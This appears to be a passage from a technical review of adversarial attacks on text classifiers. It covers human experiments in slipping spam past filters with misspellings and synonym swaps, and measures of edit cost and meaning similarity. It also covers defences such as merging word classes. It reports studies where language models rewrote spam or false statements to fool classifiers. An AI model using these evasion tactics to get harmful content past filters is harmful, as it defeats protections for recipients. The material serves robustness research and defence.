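The reported results suggest that participants' behaviour changed little. They could learn that swaps were unpenalised only from the scores of emails that passed, and only about five of 20 attempts passed with the exact filter. Scores on those emails showed little sign of improving with experience, although participants did learn to get more emails through. The more generous measure therefore probably explains much of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the printed cost penalises some deletions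 more heavily, which would have lowered some scores.

### Misspellings instead of synonyms

Participants rarely used synonyms. They made nearly 48 word additions and deletions per attempt with the exact filter. Across all tasks, synonyms accounted for less than 3% of edits and character substitutions for more than 45%. At those rates, a typical attempt included at most one or two edits involving synonyms and more than 20 involving character substitutions.

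Many of those similar spellings may be coincidences, as Ke and colleagues partly acknowledge. For example, deleting "to" from one sentence and adding "in" to another could count as a two-letter substitution. At least some misspellings were clearly deliberate, since over 22% of the two-character substitutions produced strings that are not in the dictionary. But if a large share of the other substitutions were coincidences, unrelated edits went unpenalised under the class-based cost, which would have raised scores without any change in tactics.

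The payment rule also encouraged misspelling. Nobody had to read the emails or buy anything, so participants lost no sales by writing "weigbt". *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), a study of coded language in COVID-19 misinformation, found in tests with seven language models that heavier disguise made terms harder to detect but also harder to understand. It calls for experiments with people to confirm this.

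People respell words outside experiments. *CRYPTEXT* contains more than 2 million tokens written by people online, grouped by sound into over 400,000 sets. Because the database was designed to collect respellings, it can't show whether people prefer them to synonyms. Le and colleagues add that these spellings follow no fixed rules and often depend on context.

### Filters that cover more of the email

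The ten emails differed in feature density, the fraction of their words that were in the filter's vocabulary. Emails with higher density had lower average and maximum scores. Ke and colleagues estimate that, with the noisy filter, an increase of 10 percentage points in density multiplied the odds of a blocked attempt by about 2.2. They conclude that discarding features can make a filter easier to evade, which agrees with the simulations in the previous section.

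The result for scores is partly built into the measure, which counts only words in the filter's vocabulary. A participant could rewrite the rest of an email without lowering its score, and a low-density email has more words outside that vocabulary. The result for blocked attempts avoids this problem, but the thousands of attempts cover only ten densities, and the emails may have differed in other ways that made some harder to disguise. The researchers also never changed the size of the filter's vocabulary. Giving people the same email with filters of 100, 500 and 2,000 words would be a more direct test.

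### A simulated participant

Ke and colleagues used the data to build a model of how people edit. For each word in the filter's vocabulary, a separate classifier predicts whether the participant will add or remove it in the next attempt, based on the previous two attempts, the feedback and their demographics. Another set of classifiers predicts whether the participant will replace a deleted word, on the assumption that any replacement is outside the filter's vocabulary.

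Average accuracy was over 97%, but a model that always predicted "no change" would be right at least 90% of the time, because the vocabulary had 500 words and attempts averaged fewer than 48 edits. The researchers considered accuracy insufficient and also checked whether the model could reproduce the experiment's results.

| Filter | Measure | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Plain distance | 24.02 | 28.63 |
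| Exact | Class-based cost | 30.06 | 31.61 |
| Noisy | Plain distance | 19.98 | 20.51 |
| Noisy | Class-based cost | 20.58 | 21.08 |

The model ranks the four combinations correctly and comes close for the noisy filter. For the exact filter, it reproduces only about half of the difference between the measures, 2.98 points instead of 6.04. It also learned from the same experiment, so the match is weak evidence of how well it would predict other people's edits. It could still be useful for rescoring, because an analyst could apply both measures to every email it generates.

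### Later experiments with people

Later studies have tested whether the edited text still serves its purpose, which Ke and colleagues did not test. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, 43 people tried to make a classifier misjudge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They could replace words but not add or delete any. They succeeded on 86% of reviews when any replacement was allowed, and on 49% when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar.

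Other people then read the altered reviews. Only 58% of those that had fooled the classifier under the stricter rules still conveyed the original opinion, so roughly 28% of all attempts both fooled the classifier and kept the opinion. People often fail to preserve the meaning even when they try, which is a reason not to treat every human substitution as harmless.

Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, studied the reviews whose sentiment was unchanged after the substitutions. They measured the distance between each replacement and the original word as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted vectors. The distance averaged 0.47 for people and between 0.44 and 0.69 for four automated attacks. People's replacements were further from the original words in successful attempts (0.52) than in unsuccessful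 ones (0.44).

These distances are large compared with the limits used to build some word classes. Wang and colleagues' limit, for example, is only 0.125 on this scale for vectors of length 1. A class-based measure with such a strict limit would penalise many of the swaps people make, even when readers still recognise the review's original opinion.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rewrite whole passages so that true statements looked false to a lie-detection classifier, or false ones looked true. Each participant had up to ten attempts, with feedback after each. The rewrite had to preserve the meaning and stay within 20 words of the original length, but pay did not depend on a measured distance from the original. Raters judged whether the rewrites still fitted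 a summary of the original, and the researchers excluded the 70 worst human rewrites, almost a quarter of them. The remaining human rewrites fooled the classifier about 52% of the time in both directions.

The language model Llama 3.3 made 91% of false statements look true but only 4% of true statements look false. This weakens the 2016 study's assumption that evasion is largely manual work. Much of the model's apparent skill at evasion came from rewriting alone. In a control that resembles rescoring, Pfründer and colleagues asked it simply to paraphrase the statements, without mentioning deception, and 35% of the false ones passed as true. With instructions to deceive, 54% passed on the first attempt.

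In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), people tried to get offensive messages past a classifier that the researchers retrained on earlier attempts. The attackers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 to 1.6 over three rounds. Human attackers' success can therefore depend heavily on whether the classifier has been trained on their tactics.

In a phishing experiment described in *Creative Persuasion*, Rajivan and Gonzalez (2018) gave 105 participants more points the more characters they changed from their previous email, on the theory that novelty helps to evade detection. Another 340 people then sorted the resulting emails along with ordinary ones, as they might in their own inboxes. Participants who kept to particular strategies, such as an authoritative tone, were more successful overall than those who tried a different one each time. For this kind of attacker, distance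 from an earlier text may be an advantage, but the method of persuasion has to stay constant.

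## Substitution limits and similarity scores for neural classifiers

Li and Vorobeychik designed the class-based cost for filters that record only which words an email contains. Neural classifiers such as BERT also use word order, so the same word can count for or against an email depending on the words around it. Researchers who attack or defend these classifiers rarely estimate an edit's cost to the attacker. They usually restrict edits to lists of allowed replacements, or use embeddings to score how similar two texts are. Both approaches tolerate synonyms to some degree, but the similarity scores are often just as high for antonyms.

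### At most R words, each from its own list

Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give a typical definition of the restriction. A text $X$ is a sequence of $L$ words, $x_1, \ldots, x_L$, and each word $x_i$ has a substitution set $S_{x_i}$ that includes the word itself. The attacker may send any text in

$$S_X = \{\,X' : \lVert X' - X\rVert_0 \le R,\;\; x'_i \in S_{x_i} \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

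Here $\lVert X' - X\rVert_0$ is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the two texts differ. The attacker can therefore replace up to $R$ words but can't add or delete any.

Ye and colleagues' substitution sets contain every word whose counter-fitted vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word's vector. Morris and colleagues point out that a minimum cosine similarity is equivalent to a maximum Euclidean distance when all vectors have length 1. A minimum similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.63, which is looser than the 0.5 that Wang and colleagues chose. The comparison is approximate because Ye and colleagues also adjusted the vectors in another way.

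If each word in a 20-word text has five choices, including itself, and every word may change, there are $5^{20}$ permitted texts, or about 95 trillion. With a limit of $R$ changes, the number is

$$\sum_{m=0}^{R} \binom{20}{m}\, 4^m$$

This gives 81 texts for $R = 1$, 76,081 for $R = 3$ and about 17 million for $R = 5$. Ye and colleagues mainly consider the hardest case, in which all the words may change at once. A defender can't test every text in that case, so some researchers look for certificates, which the next section discusses.

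The restriction is equivalent to a distance in which keeping a word adds 0, replacing it with a listed word adds 1, and any other edit adds infinity. An attacker limited to a total distance of $R$ can then send exactly the texts in $S_X$. The table compares these values with the adjustable class-based cost at $p = 0$, for edits to "Winner, claim your money".

| Edit | Class-based cost, free swaps | Substitution limit |
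|---|---|---|
| Swap "money" for "cash" | 0 | 1 |
| Delete "money" | 1 | Infinite |
| Add "meeting" | 1 | Infinite |
| Replace "money" with "meeting" | 2 | Infinite |

Both measures favour synonyms, but they can lead to different conclusions about the same filter. An attacker could evade the earlier five-word filter by swapping "money" for "cash" and "offer" for "deal". The minimal evasion cost was 0 with free swaps, but it is 2 under the substitution limit, so the filter passes a test with $R = 1$.

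A filter can also pass a substitution test because the lists omit the words that would defeat it. The minimal evasion cost is then infinite, although a spammer could still delete two words from the email. Dalvi and colleagues' filter missed every spam email when the attacker could add words, and no substitution test would have revealed that weakness. Assigning infinite cost to other edits is therefore a reasonable way to define a test, but it poorly describes what a spammer would refuse to do.

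When $R = L$, the limit on the number of changes has no effect, so any listed swaps are allowed and all other edits remain impossible. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* uses the same rule for DNA, setting the distance to zero between sequences that encode the same protein through synonymous substitutions and to infinity otherwise. This strict rule suits DNA because the genetic code determines exactly which substitutions are synonymous, whereas English has no equivalent.

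Counting positions handles repeated words correctly, since changing one of several occurrences of "money" to "cash" gives a distance of 1 instead of registering as an added word.

The number of changed words is a crude guide to how much the meaning has changed. Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026), in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, replaced words in programming instructions with their neighbours in an ordinary GloVe embedding. One instruction was to write a Java program that replaces "a specified character" with another. Changing two words could produce "an applicable character", which is clumsy but understandable, or "a specified protagonist while another character", which makes no sense. Both versions drew replacements only from each word's two nearest neighbours, so limiting the number of changes and the list of candidate words did not guarantee a sensible text.

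Yang and colleagues measure the share of words replaced, so a limit of 10% permits two changes in a 20-word message and 20 in a 200-word email. This makes texts of different lengths easier to compare, but it still counts every replacement equally.

### Prices that depend on the pair of words

An edit distance can include insertions and deletions without giving them prohibitively large weights. Applied to words, Levenshtein distance adds 1 for each insertion, deletion or replacement, whether the new word is a synonym, an antonym or a misspelling. *Word Embedding based Edit Distance* (2018) weights these edits unequally. Replacing a word with a synonym adds very little to the distance. Deleting a word adds less than usual if the other text has a synonym for it in another position, and the same applies to insertions.

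The discount for words that appear elsewhere in the other text is useful when the attacker moves words around. Changing "Winner, claim your money" to "Claim your money, winner" takes one deletion and one insertion, so the ordinary distance is 2. With the discount, both edits should add little to the distance because the same word appears in both texts. Replacing a word with its antonym can also add little if the embedding places the two close together. A misspelling with no vector probably adds as much as an unrelated word.

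Word mover's distance uses the embedding more directly. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, treat each text as a collection of points, one for each word, and calculate the least movement needed to turn one collection into the other:

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, c(i,j) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_j T_{ij} = d_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = d'_j$$

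The weight $d_i$ is the share of the first text's words that are word $i$, and $d'_j$ is the share of the second text's words that are word $j$. $T_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from word $i$ to word $j$, and $c(i,j)$ is the Euclidean distance between the two words' vectors. The two conditions ensure that all the weight leaves the first text and that each word $j$ in the second text receives exactly $d'_j$.

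Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with a sentence about Obama speaking to the media in Illinois. After they remove common words such as "the", the sentences share no words, but the distance between them is only 1.07. A sentence about a band giving a concert in Japan is further from the first sentence, at 1.63.

Suppose the attacker's text is "cheap loans", with a weight of one half on each word. Suppose also that the vector for "cheap" is 0.8 from the vectors for both "inexpensive" and "expensive", as it might be in an ordinary embedding, and 1.2 from the vector for "loans". Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" moves half the weight a distance of 0.8, so the word mover's distance is 0.4. The table gives the results for four edits.

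| New text | Word edits | Letter edits | Word mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| inexpensive loans | 1 | 9 | 0.4 |
| expensive loans | 1 | 8 | 0.4 |
| chaep loans | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| loans | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |

Substituting the synonym gives a smaller distance than deleting the word, as intended, but so does substituting the antonym. Counter-fitted vectors could correct this. If the vectors for "cheap" and "expensive" have length 1 and are at a right angle, they are 1.41 apart, and replacing one word with the other gives a word mover's distance of 0.71.

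The misspelling and the deletion produce the same distance because Kusner and colleagues drop words that have no vector. Their embedding covers 3 million words and phrases from news articles, so some common misspellings may have vectors. A new misspelling probably won't, so an attacker who invents one will appear to have deleted the word.

Word mover's distance includes the adjustable class-based cost as a special case, although Kusner and colleagues don't discuss this. For two texts with $n$ words each, counting repeats, the embedding distances can be replaced with 0 for the same word, $p$ for different words in the same class, and 2 for words in different classes. When $p$ is between 0 and 2, the optimal movement leaves unchanged words in place and makes as many within-class swaps as possible. Multiplying the resulting distance by $n$ gives the adjustable cost. Word mover's distance can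 therefore be seen as a class-based cost with a separate distance for each pair of words.

In other respects, this distance is less strict than a class-based cost. It ignores word order, so rearranging a sentence doesn't change it. The standard list of common words that Kusner and colleagues removed includes "not", so inserting "not" into a text would leave the distance from the original at zero. Because the word weights sum to 1, changing one word in a 100-word email has a tenth of the effect of the same change in a ten-word message. A limit on this distance therefore allows more word changes in a longer text.

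### Cosine similarity between whole texts

A sentence embedding represents a sentence or message as a single vector, and researchers often compare two messages by the cosine similarity of their vectors. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), for example, an altered text counts as a valid attack only if it changes the classifier's label and its similarity to the original is at least a minimum, $\varepsilon_{min}$. The similarity function is often the cosine between vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural model trained to produce sentence embeddings.

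The minimum score is hard to choose. In the earlier example from *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, the light rewrite scored 0.992, but a string of meaningless letters scored 0.735, which is surprisingly high given that cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1. The paper suggests a minimum of 0.9 as an example, which would accept the rewrite and reject the letters. But nonsense is easy to separate from a good rewrite, and the example doesn't include a harder case, such as an email with the opposite meaning.

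*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their cosine similarity was 0.96. Negating one of the sentences raised the similarity to 0.98, so any minimum similarity that accepts the harmless change in this example also accepts the negation.

Cosine similarity doesn't always fail so badly. In an example from *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems* (2021), a translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" scored 0.61, while a correct translation that used "cheerfulness" scored 0.79. The sentence was short, so the wrong word probably affected the vector more than the negation did in the long sentence about funding.

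### Matching words in context

BERTScore compares texts word by word, using vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, introduced it to evaluate machine translations and image captions. It first divides each text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gets a vector for each token from a model such as BERT. It then matches every token with the most similar token in the other text. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the two averages are

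$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x} \max_{x'_j \in x'} x_i \cdot x'_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_{x'_j \in x'} \max_{x_i \in x} x_i \cdot x'_j$$

In these formulas, $x_i$ and $x'_j$ are the token vectors. Recall, $R$, falls when a token in the original has no good match in the new text, and precision, $P$, falls when a token in the new text has no good match in the original. The final score is $2PR/(P+R)$.

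Suppose again that an attacker replaces "cheap" in "cheap loans", and that the old and new words have a similarity of 0.9. If the vector for "loans" stays the same, recall, precision and the score are all 0.95. In a 20-word text, the same swap would give 0.995. An average can therefore hide one bad replacement, although these figures ignore the swap's effect on neighbouring vectors.

Similarity scores use the same calculation for synonyms and antonyms, so the result depends on the words' vectors. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) notes that modern neural embeddings still have trouble separating antonyms from synonyms. A translation that replaced "happiness" with "anger" got a BERTScore of 0.85.

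*BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) tested this more systematically by inserting errors into translations, some of which reversed the sentiment while others were harmless. For each of the three scores, the average differed by at most 3 points out of 100 between translations with one serious error and those with one harmless error. METEOR is the closest of the three to a class-based measure, since it can match words through a list of synonyms, but it did little better at penalising the serious errors.

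A misspelling can lower a similarity score more than an antonym can. BERT splits unfamiliar words into shorter pieces, so a misspelling still gets vectors, but they may be far from those of the intended word. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) examined pairs of single words that people had rated as the closest paraphrases. The pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.76. "Garbage" and "trash" scored 0.96, while "totally" and the misspelt "completly" scored 0.51. The correctly spelt synonyms "fervor" and "enthusiasm" scored almost as low, at 0.52.

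The usual scores are also hard to interpret because most of them fall within a narrow range. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the average score $b$ for a million pairs of unrelated sentences and rescale each score $R$ to

$$\frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

If $b$ were 0.8, for example, a score of 0.85 would become 0.25. This makes it clearer that 0.85 may be a poor score, but it can't help separate antonyms from synonyms because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

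Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore agreed better with human ratings of translations than earlier scores did. This is weaker evidence that BERTScore works on adversarial text, because an attack searches for whatever edits get past the classifier, including any that exploit weaknesses in the score.

### A score for meaning and spelling

Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, avoid choosing a minimum similarity. They ask how many words an attacker could swap in a real news story before it stopped being credible, and see no easy way to set one limit for different tasks. Their benchmark, BODEGA, instead scores every successful attack by how much of the original it preserves:

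$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic score} \times \text{character score}$$

The confusion score is 1 if the classifier's decision changes and 0 if it doesn't. The semantic score comes from BLEURT, a neural model trained to rate how well one sentence matches another in meaning. BLEURT's training included artificial contradictions, so it should penalise a negation more than BERTScore does. The character score is

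$$1 - \frac{\text{Levenshtein distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

"Winner, claim your money" has 24 characters. Replacing "money" with "cash" takes five letter edits, so the character score is $1 - 5/24$, or 0.79. Replacing "money" with "debt" also takes five edits and gives the same score, so detecting the change in meaning depends on BLEURT. Replacing "money" with "m0ney" takes one edit and gives 0.96.

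Multiplying the scores penalises even a perfect synonym for its different spelling. If BLEURT gave "cash" 0.95 and "m0ney" 0.90, their BODEGA scores would be 0.75 and 0.86. The misspelling would score higher, although a spammer who wants to look professional might prefer the synonym. The character score also treats every letter substitution alike. Przybyła and colleagues include it partly to credit disguises such as "ca||" for "call", but "caxx" would get the same character score.

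An example from Przybyła and colleagues shows how hard it is to judge small edits. A sentence that began "Despite the hysteria of the left" argued that the Trump administration had been firm with Russia. An attack changed "Despite" to "Given", and a classifier that had labeled the sentence propaganda with 95% confidence no longer flagged it. They describe this as a good-quality attack with a small change in meaning. Yet the new word presents the hysteria as a reason to accept the argument rather than an objection to it.

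A single average can also hide differences between attacks. An attack that always succeeds but preserves half the text scores 0.5, as does one that succeeds half the time with almost invisible edits. BODEGA therefore reports the three components separately as well.

### Tests with synonyms, random words and opposites

Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert (2026), in *Distance-to-Distance Ratio*, tested whether similarity scores can distinguish synonyms from random words. They took 500 excerpts, averaging about 46 words, from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*, a book about computer crime. In each excerpt they replaced one, two or three words, once with synonyms and once with random words. A useful score should be higher for the synonym version.

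They compared two kinds of cosine similarity with a new measure. One cosine used the average of all the token vectors, and the other used only the vector of a special token at the end, which a language model computes from the whole text. The new measure, the distance-to-distance ratio, compares the size of the change before and after the model takes context into account:

$$\text{DDR} = \frac{\max_i d(x_i, x'_i)}{\max_i d(y_i, y'_i)}$$

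Here $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ before the model processes the text, $y_i$ is its vector afterwards, and $d$ is the straight-line distance between vectors scaled to length 1. Qureshi and colleagues expect a high ratio for a synonym, because the substitution should have little effect once the model includes the context. Taking the largest change also prevents the unchanged words from diluting it, as they do in an average.

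Each excerpt received one score with synonyms substituted and another with random words. A correlation near 1 between the two suggests that the score depends mostly on the excerpt and hardly on the kind of replacement. With one word changed, the correlation was 0.94 for the average vector, 0.50 for the final token and 0.47 for the new ratio. With three words changed, it rose to 0.93 for the final token and 0.67 for the ratio.

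A low correlation isn't enough to show that a score works. With one word changed, the final token had nearly the same correlation as the new ratio, but its scores for synonyms and random words overlapped almost completely. Qureshi and colleagues report a clear gap between the two sets of scores for the ratio, but they measured it on each method's own scale, so its size can't be compared between methods. The share of excerpts in which the synonym scored higher than the random word would have been easier to interpret.

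The test was also easier than an attack would be. In one example, the random replacement produced the ungrammatical "than relations" from "good relations". The study included no antonyms, which usually fit the sentence. The same example replaced "good" with "right" as a synonym, so even the synonyms could be doubtful. The ratio requires texts with the same number of tokens, so it can't score most insertions and deletions, or a misspelling that BERT-like models split into extra pieces.

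*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two sentences with opposite meanings. One calls a project a complete success that exceeded all expectations, and the other calls it a complete failure that fell short of them. The pair got a BERTScore of 0.964 and a Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity of 0.819.

The paper contrasts this with a spam text message that urged people to call a phone number about a customer service announcement. A language model rewrote it as a polite note about billing changes, with the same number. The rewrite evaded the classifier and could still serve the spammer's purpose, but its BERTScore against the original was only 0.829 and its cosine similarity was 0.287. By both scores, the contradictory sentences were much closer to each other than the two spam messages were.

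The first result is a clear failure if the scores are supposed to measure meaning. The second is less clear, because a customer service announcement and a billing change are different messages. A low similarity score may accurately reflect the differences in wording and meaning but be of little use for estimating the spammer's loss. Sultana and colleagues' broader criticism of BERTScore relies partly on earlier research, which found that BERT handles negation, antonyms, names and numbers unreliably.

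### Asking a language model

Sultana and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o to rate similarity from 1 to 10, and it gave the success and failure sentences a 1. Other recent studies give language-model judges more specific instructions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) asks the judge whether two questions entail each other, meaning that if either is true or applies, so must the other. The new question must also keep all key information, add nothing irrelevant, and have the same correct answer.

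Checking entailment in both directions can catch changes in meaning that a similarity score can miss. A sentence about success doesn't entail one about failure, however many words they share. Deleting an important detail also fails the test, because the shorter text doesn't entail the longer one. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) uses an entailment model for similar reasons in tests of medical language models.

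Language-model judges also make mistakes. In one of Sultana and colleagues' attacks on spam filters, Llama 3 both wrote the altered messages and judged their similarity to the originals. It rated many of them as highly similar even though they contained only fragments of the original. For fake news, the attack sometimes inserted invented events, and the altered text still got a high rating.

Choosing a threshold also remains a problem. Llama 3 gave ratings of 1 or 2 to dissimilar pairs and 6 or more to similar ones, and never used the numbers between. When Sultana and colleagues raised the required rating from 5 to 7, the attack's success rate on text messages fell from 63% to 41% with Llama 3. With GPT-4o it rose from 48% to 52%, which they attribute to random variation in the model's answers.

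*perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording texts, used a separate, stronger model to judge 313 pairs of texts, three times each. The paper also reports edit distance, since a judge can easily approve a rewrite that changes almost nothing. Cosine similarity largely agreed with the judge's verdicts, which seems to contradict the examples of negation. But the tool is designed to preserve meaning, so its output may contain few of the reversals of meaning that cosine similarity misses.

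Some researchers instead use the task to define whether two texts have the same meaning. In *Brittlebench* (2026), an altered question is equivalent to the original if its correct answer is unchanged and it still contains the information needed to answer it. The paper adds checks by people and a language model for riskier edits such as typos and deleted words. This definition suits questions with specific answers. In spam filtering, where the correct answer is either "spam" or "legitimate", an unchanged label is a much weaker condition, because an advertisement for cheap loans and one for slimming pills are both spam. A judge that checks only the label would accept one as a rewrite of the other, so a measure of closeness must also specify which parts of the original message a rewrite has to keep.

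## Classifiers built or trained to withstand within-class swaps

The same measures of closeness can help classifier designers. If a spammer can easily replace "money" with "cash", a designer can make the filter treat the two words as one, train it on emails that contain such swaps, or try to prove that no permitted swap changes its label. All three defences protect only against edits the designer expects, so they depend on the choice of measure.

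### One feature for each class

The simplest defence, which Li and Vorobeychik proposed in 2014 as "equivalence-based classification", gives the filter one feature for each word class. The feature is 1 if the email contains any member of the class and 0 otherwise. If the filter uses word frequencies, the feature is the combined frequency of the words in the class.

A free swap doesn't change the filter's input. "Winner, claim your money" and "Winner, claim your cash" have the same feature vector, so any classifier that uses these features gives them the same label. Every edit with a cost of 0 under the printed 2014 formula also leaves the feature vector unchanged, because it removes at least one word from each class it affects and adds at least one word from the same class, so the class is present before and after. Class totals are better features for the adjustable cost because, when $p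 = 0$, that cost is 0 only if every total stays the same.

Merging words discards information when two synonyms differ in how strongly they signal spam. Suppose a designer has 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, none of which contains both "money" and "funds".

| Feature | Spam emails | Legitimate emails | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "money" | 200 | 20 | 10 to 1 |
| "funds" | 20 | 80 | 1 to 4 |
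| Either word | 220 | 100 | 2.2 to 1 |

As a separate feature, "funds" is evidence that an email is legitimate. Merging it with "money" makes it evidence of spam, and makes "money" much weaker evidence of spam. The filter will probably make more mistakes on legitimate emails about funds and on unaltered spam. The lost information was of little use against spammers who know the filter, since they would have replaced "money" with "funds" anyway.

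Merging can also make deletions more effective. The five-word filter from the section on class size flagged totals above 2, and the ideal text was "money", "cheap" and "offer". If its designer keeps the threshold and gives each class the average score of its members, "money" and "cash" each score 1.25, and "offer" and "deal" each score 0.5. With "cheap" at 1.5, the ideal text totals 3.25. Swapping words within a class doesn't change the total, but deleting "money" lowers it to 2 and gets the email through.

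| Cost of a swap | Minimal evasion cost, separate words | Minimal evasion cost, classes |
|---|---|---|
| $p = 0$ | 0 | 1 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| $p = 1$ | 2 | 1 |

In this example, merging helps the designer only if swaps cost the attacker less than 0.5. Retraining the filter would change its scores and perhaps its threshold, so the break-even cost would change too.

Li and Vorobeychik tested the defence against simulated attackers, some with 5 queries and a cost budget of 5, others with 10 queries and a cost budget of 20. On the Enron emails, it often did much better than two versions of an earlier defence that also models the contest as a game. On Ling-spam it did relatively poorly, although an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error rate there.

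One plausible reason is that Ling-spam's legitimate emails come from a linguistics mailing list, and their specialised vocabulary makes them easy to recognise. There was therefore less evasion to prevent, but merging words still blurred some useful distinctions.

### One code for each cluster

The synonym encoding method of Wang and colleagues replaces each word with the code of its cluster before the text reaches the neural classifier. This preserves word order, which neural classifiers use and an unordered list of classes would lose. The designer uses the same network as before and trains it on the encoded texts in the usual way.

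The table shows accuracy with and without the encoding. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy under three synonym attacks. These figures come from samples of 200 texts, so small differences mean little.

| Data and model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, worst attack | Encoded, no attack | Encoded, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 88.7% | 4.4% | 86.8% | 66.4% |
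| Film reviews, BERT | 92.3% | 24.5% | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| News topics, convolutional network | 92.3% | 36.0% | 89.7% | 80.0% |
| News topics, BERT | 94.6% | 58.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Yahoo questions, convolutional network | 68.4% | 10.3% | 65.8% | 49.4% |
| Yahoo questions, BERT | 77.7% | 15.7% | 76.2% | 66.4% |

The encoding lowered accuracy on unaltered texts by less than 3 percentage points and prevented most of the damage from attacks. A swap within a cluster can't change the label, so the remaining damage probably occurred because the attacks drew replacements from each word's nearest neighbours, some of which belong to other clusters.

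The order in which the procedure assigns codes affects how often this happens. With a random order, the encoding protected poorly, though still better than training on a limited number of attacked texts. Assigning codes to the 5,000 most common words first was enough for good results with the smaller networks, and 400 were enough for BERT. Accuracy under attack was highest with a distance limit of 0.5.

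To test whether merging words might erase important distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news articles with arbitrary words, and an ordinary network's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence that merging is safe, because a long article contains many clues to its topic and losing a few at random does little harm. An encoding merges the same words in every text, and a short spam message may depend on one or two of the merged words.

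### Stable codes and informative codes

Jones and colleagues built their typo clusters by balancing scores for stability (one code for a sentence and its misspelt versions) and fidelity (different codes for different sentences). They needed both because giving every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable but useless, and leaving every word unchanged would preserve all the information but offer no protection.

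Stable codes make it possible to measure accuracy against every permitted misspelling. In one data set, film reviews had about $10^{97}$ permitted versions each on average, far too many to test. After encoding, 66% of those reviews had only one possible code, and most of the rest had a few. A program can run the classifier on each of a review's possible codes and check whether any produces an error.

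| System | Unaltered text | Limited search for errors | All permitted misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | Not measurable |
| BERT trained with random misspellings | 83.1% | 12.2% | Not measurable |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | Not measurable |
| BERT with joined chains | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with clusters | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

These are averages over six language tasks. Clusters lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text by 3.9 points on the least affected task and 15.5 on the most affected. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people attack the system. If a share $a$ of the texts come from attackers, the average accuracies in the table imply that clusters are better when

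$$76.1(1-a) + 71.3a > 86.2(1-a) + 6.6a$$

This holds when $a$ is above about 13.5%. The true break-even point may be lower, because a more thorough search could reduce ordinary BERT's 6.6% further.

As Jones and colleagues gave more weight to fidelity, accuracy on unaltered text rose, but so did the gap between it and accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack therefore rose at first and then fell. The best balance came at an intermediate weight, where some words still shared codes.

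Merging whole chains of linked words into one class worked tolerably for misspellings but fails badly for synonyms. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, considered merging all words linked through their nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. This would have put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that treated these as the same word could hardly distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Most of the remaining words had no neighbours, so merging would not have protected them.

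### Training against the attacker's best reply

A designer can also keep every word separate and choose the filter's scores with the attacker's response in mind. Li and Vorobeychik model this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the others respond. The designer chooses a linear filter, and each spammer then looks for the lowest-cost text that gets past it. The designer's aim is

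$$\min_w \;\; \alpha \sum_{j:\,y_j=-1} l(-w^\top x_j) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{j:\,y_j=1} l\big(w^\top F(x_j;w)\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $w$ is the list of word scores, $x_j$ is an email, and $y_j$ is −1 if it is legitimate and 1 if it is spam. The loss $l(z) = \max(0, 1-z)$ is 0 when the filter classifies an email correctly by a margin of at least 1, and increases as the filter gets it more wrong. The weight $\alpha$ balances errors on legitimate email against missed spam. The last term penalises large scores, which pushes many of them to 0, removing those words from the filter.

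The main difference from ordinary training is $F(x_j; w)$, the text that spammer $j$ sends in response to the filter. If no evasion fits the spammer's cost budget, the spammer sends the ideal text. Any change to the scores can change these responses, so the designer can't calculate the responses once and then train as usual.

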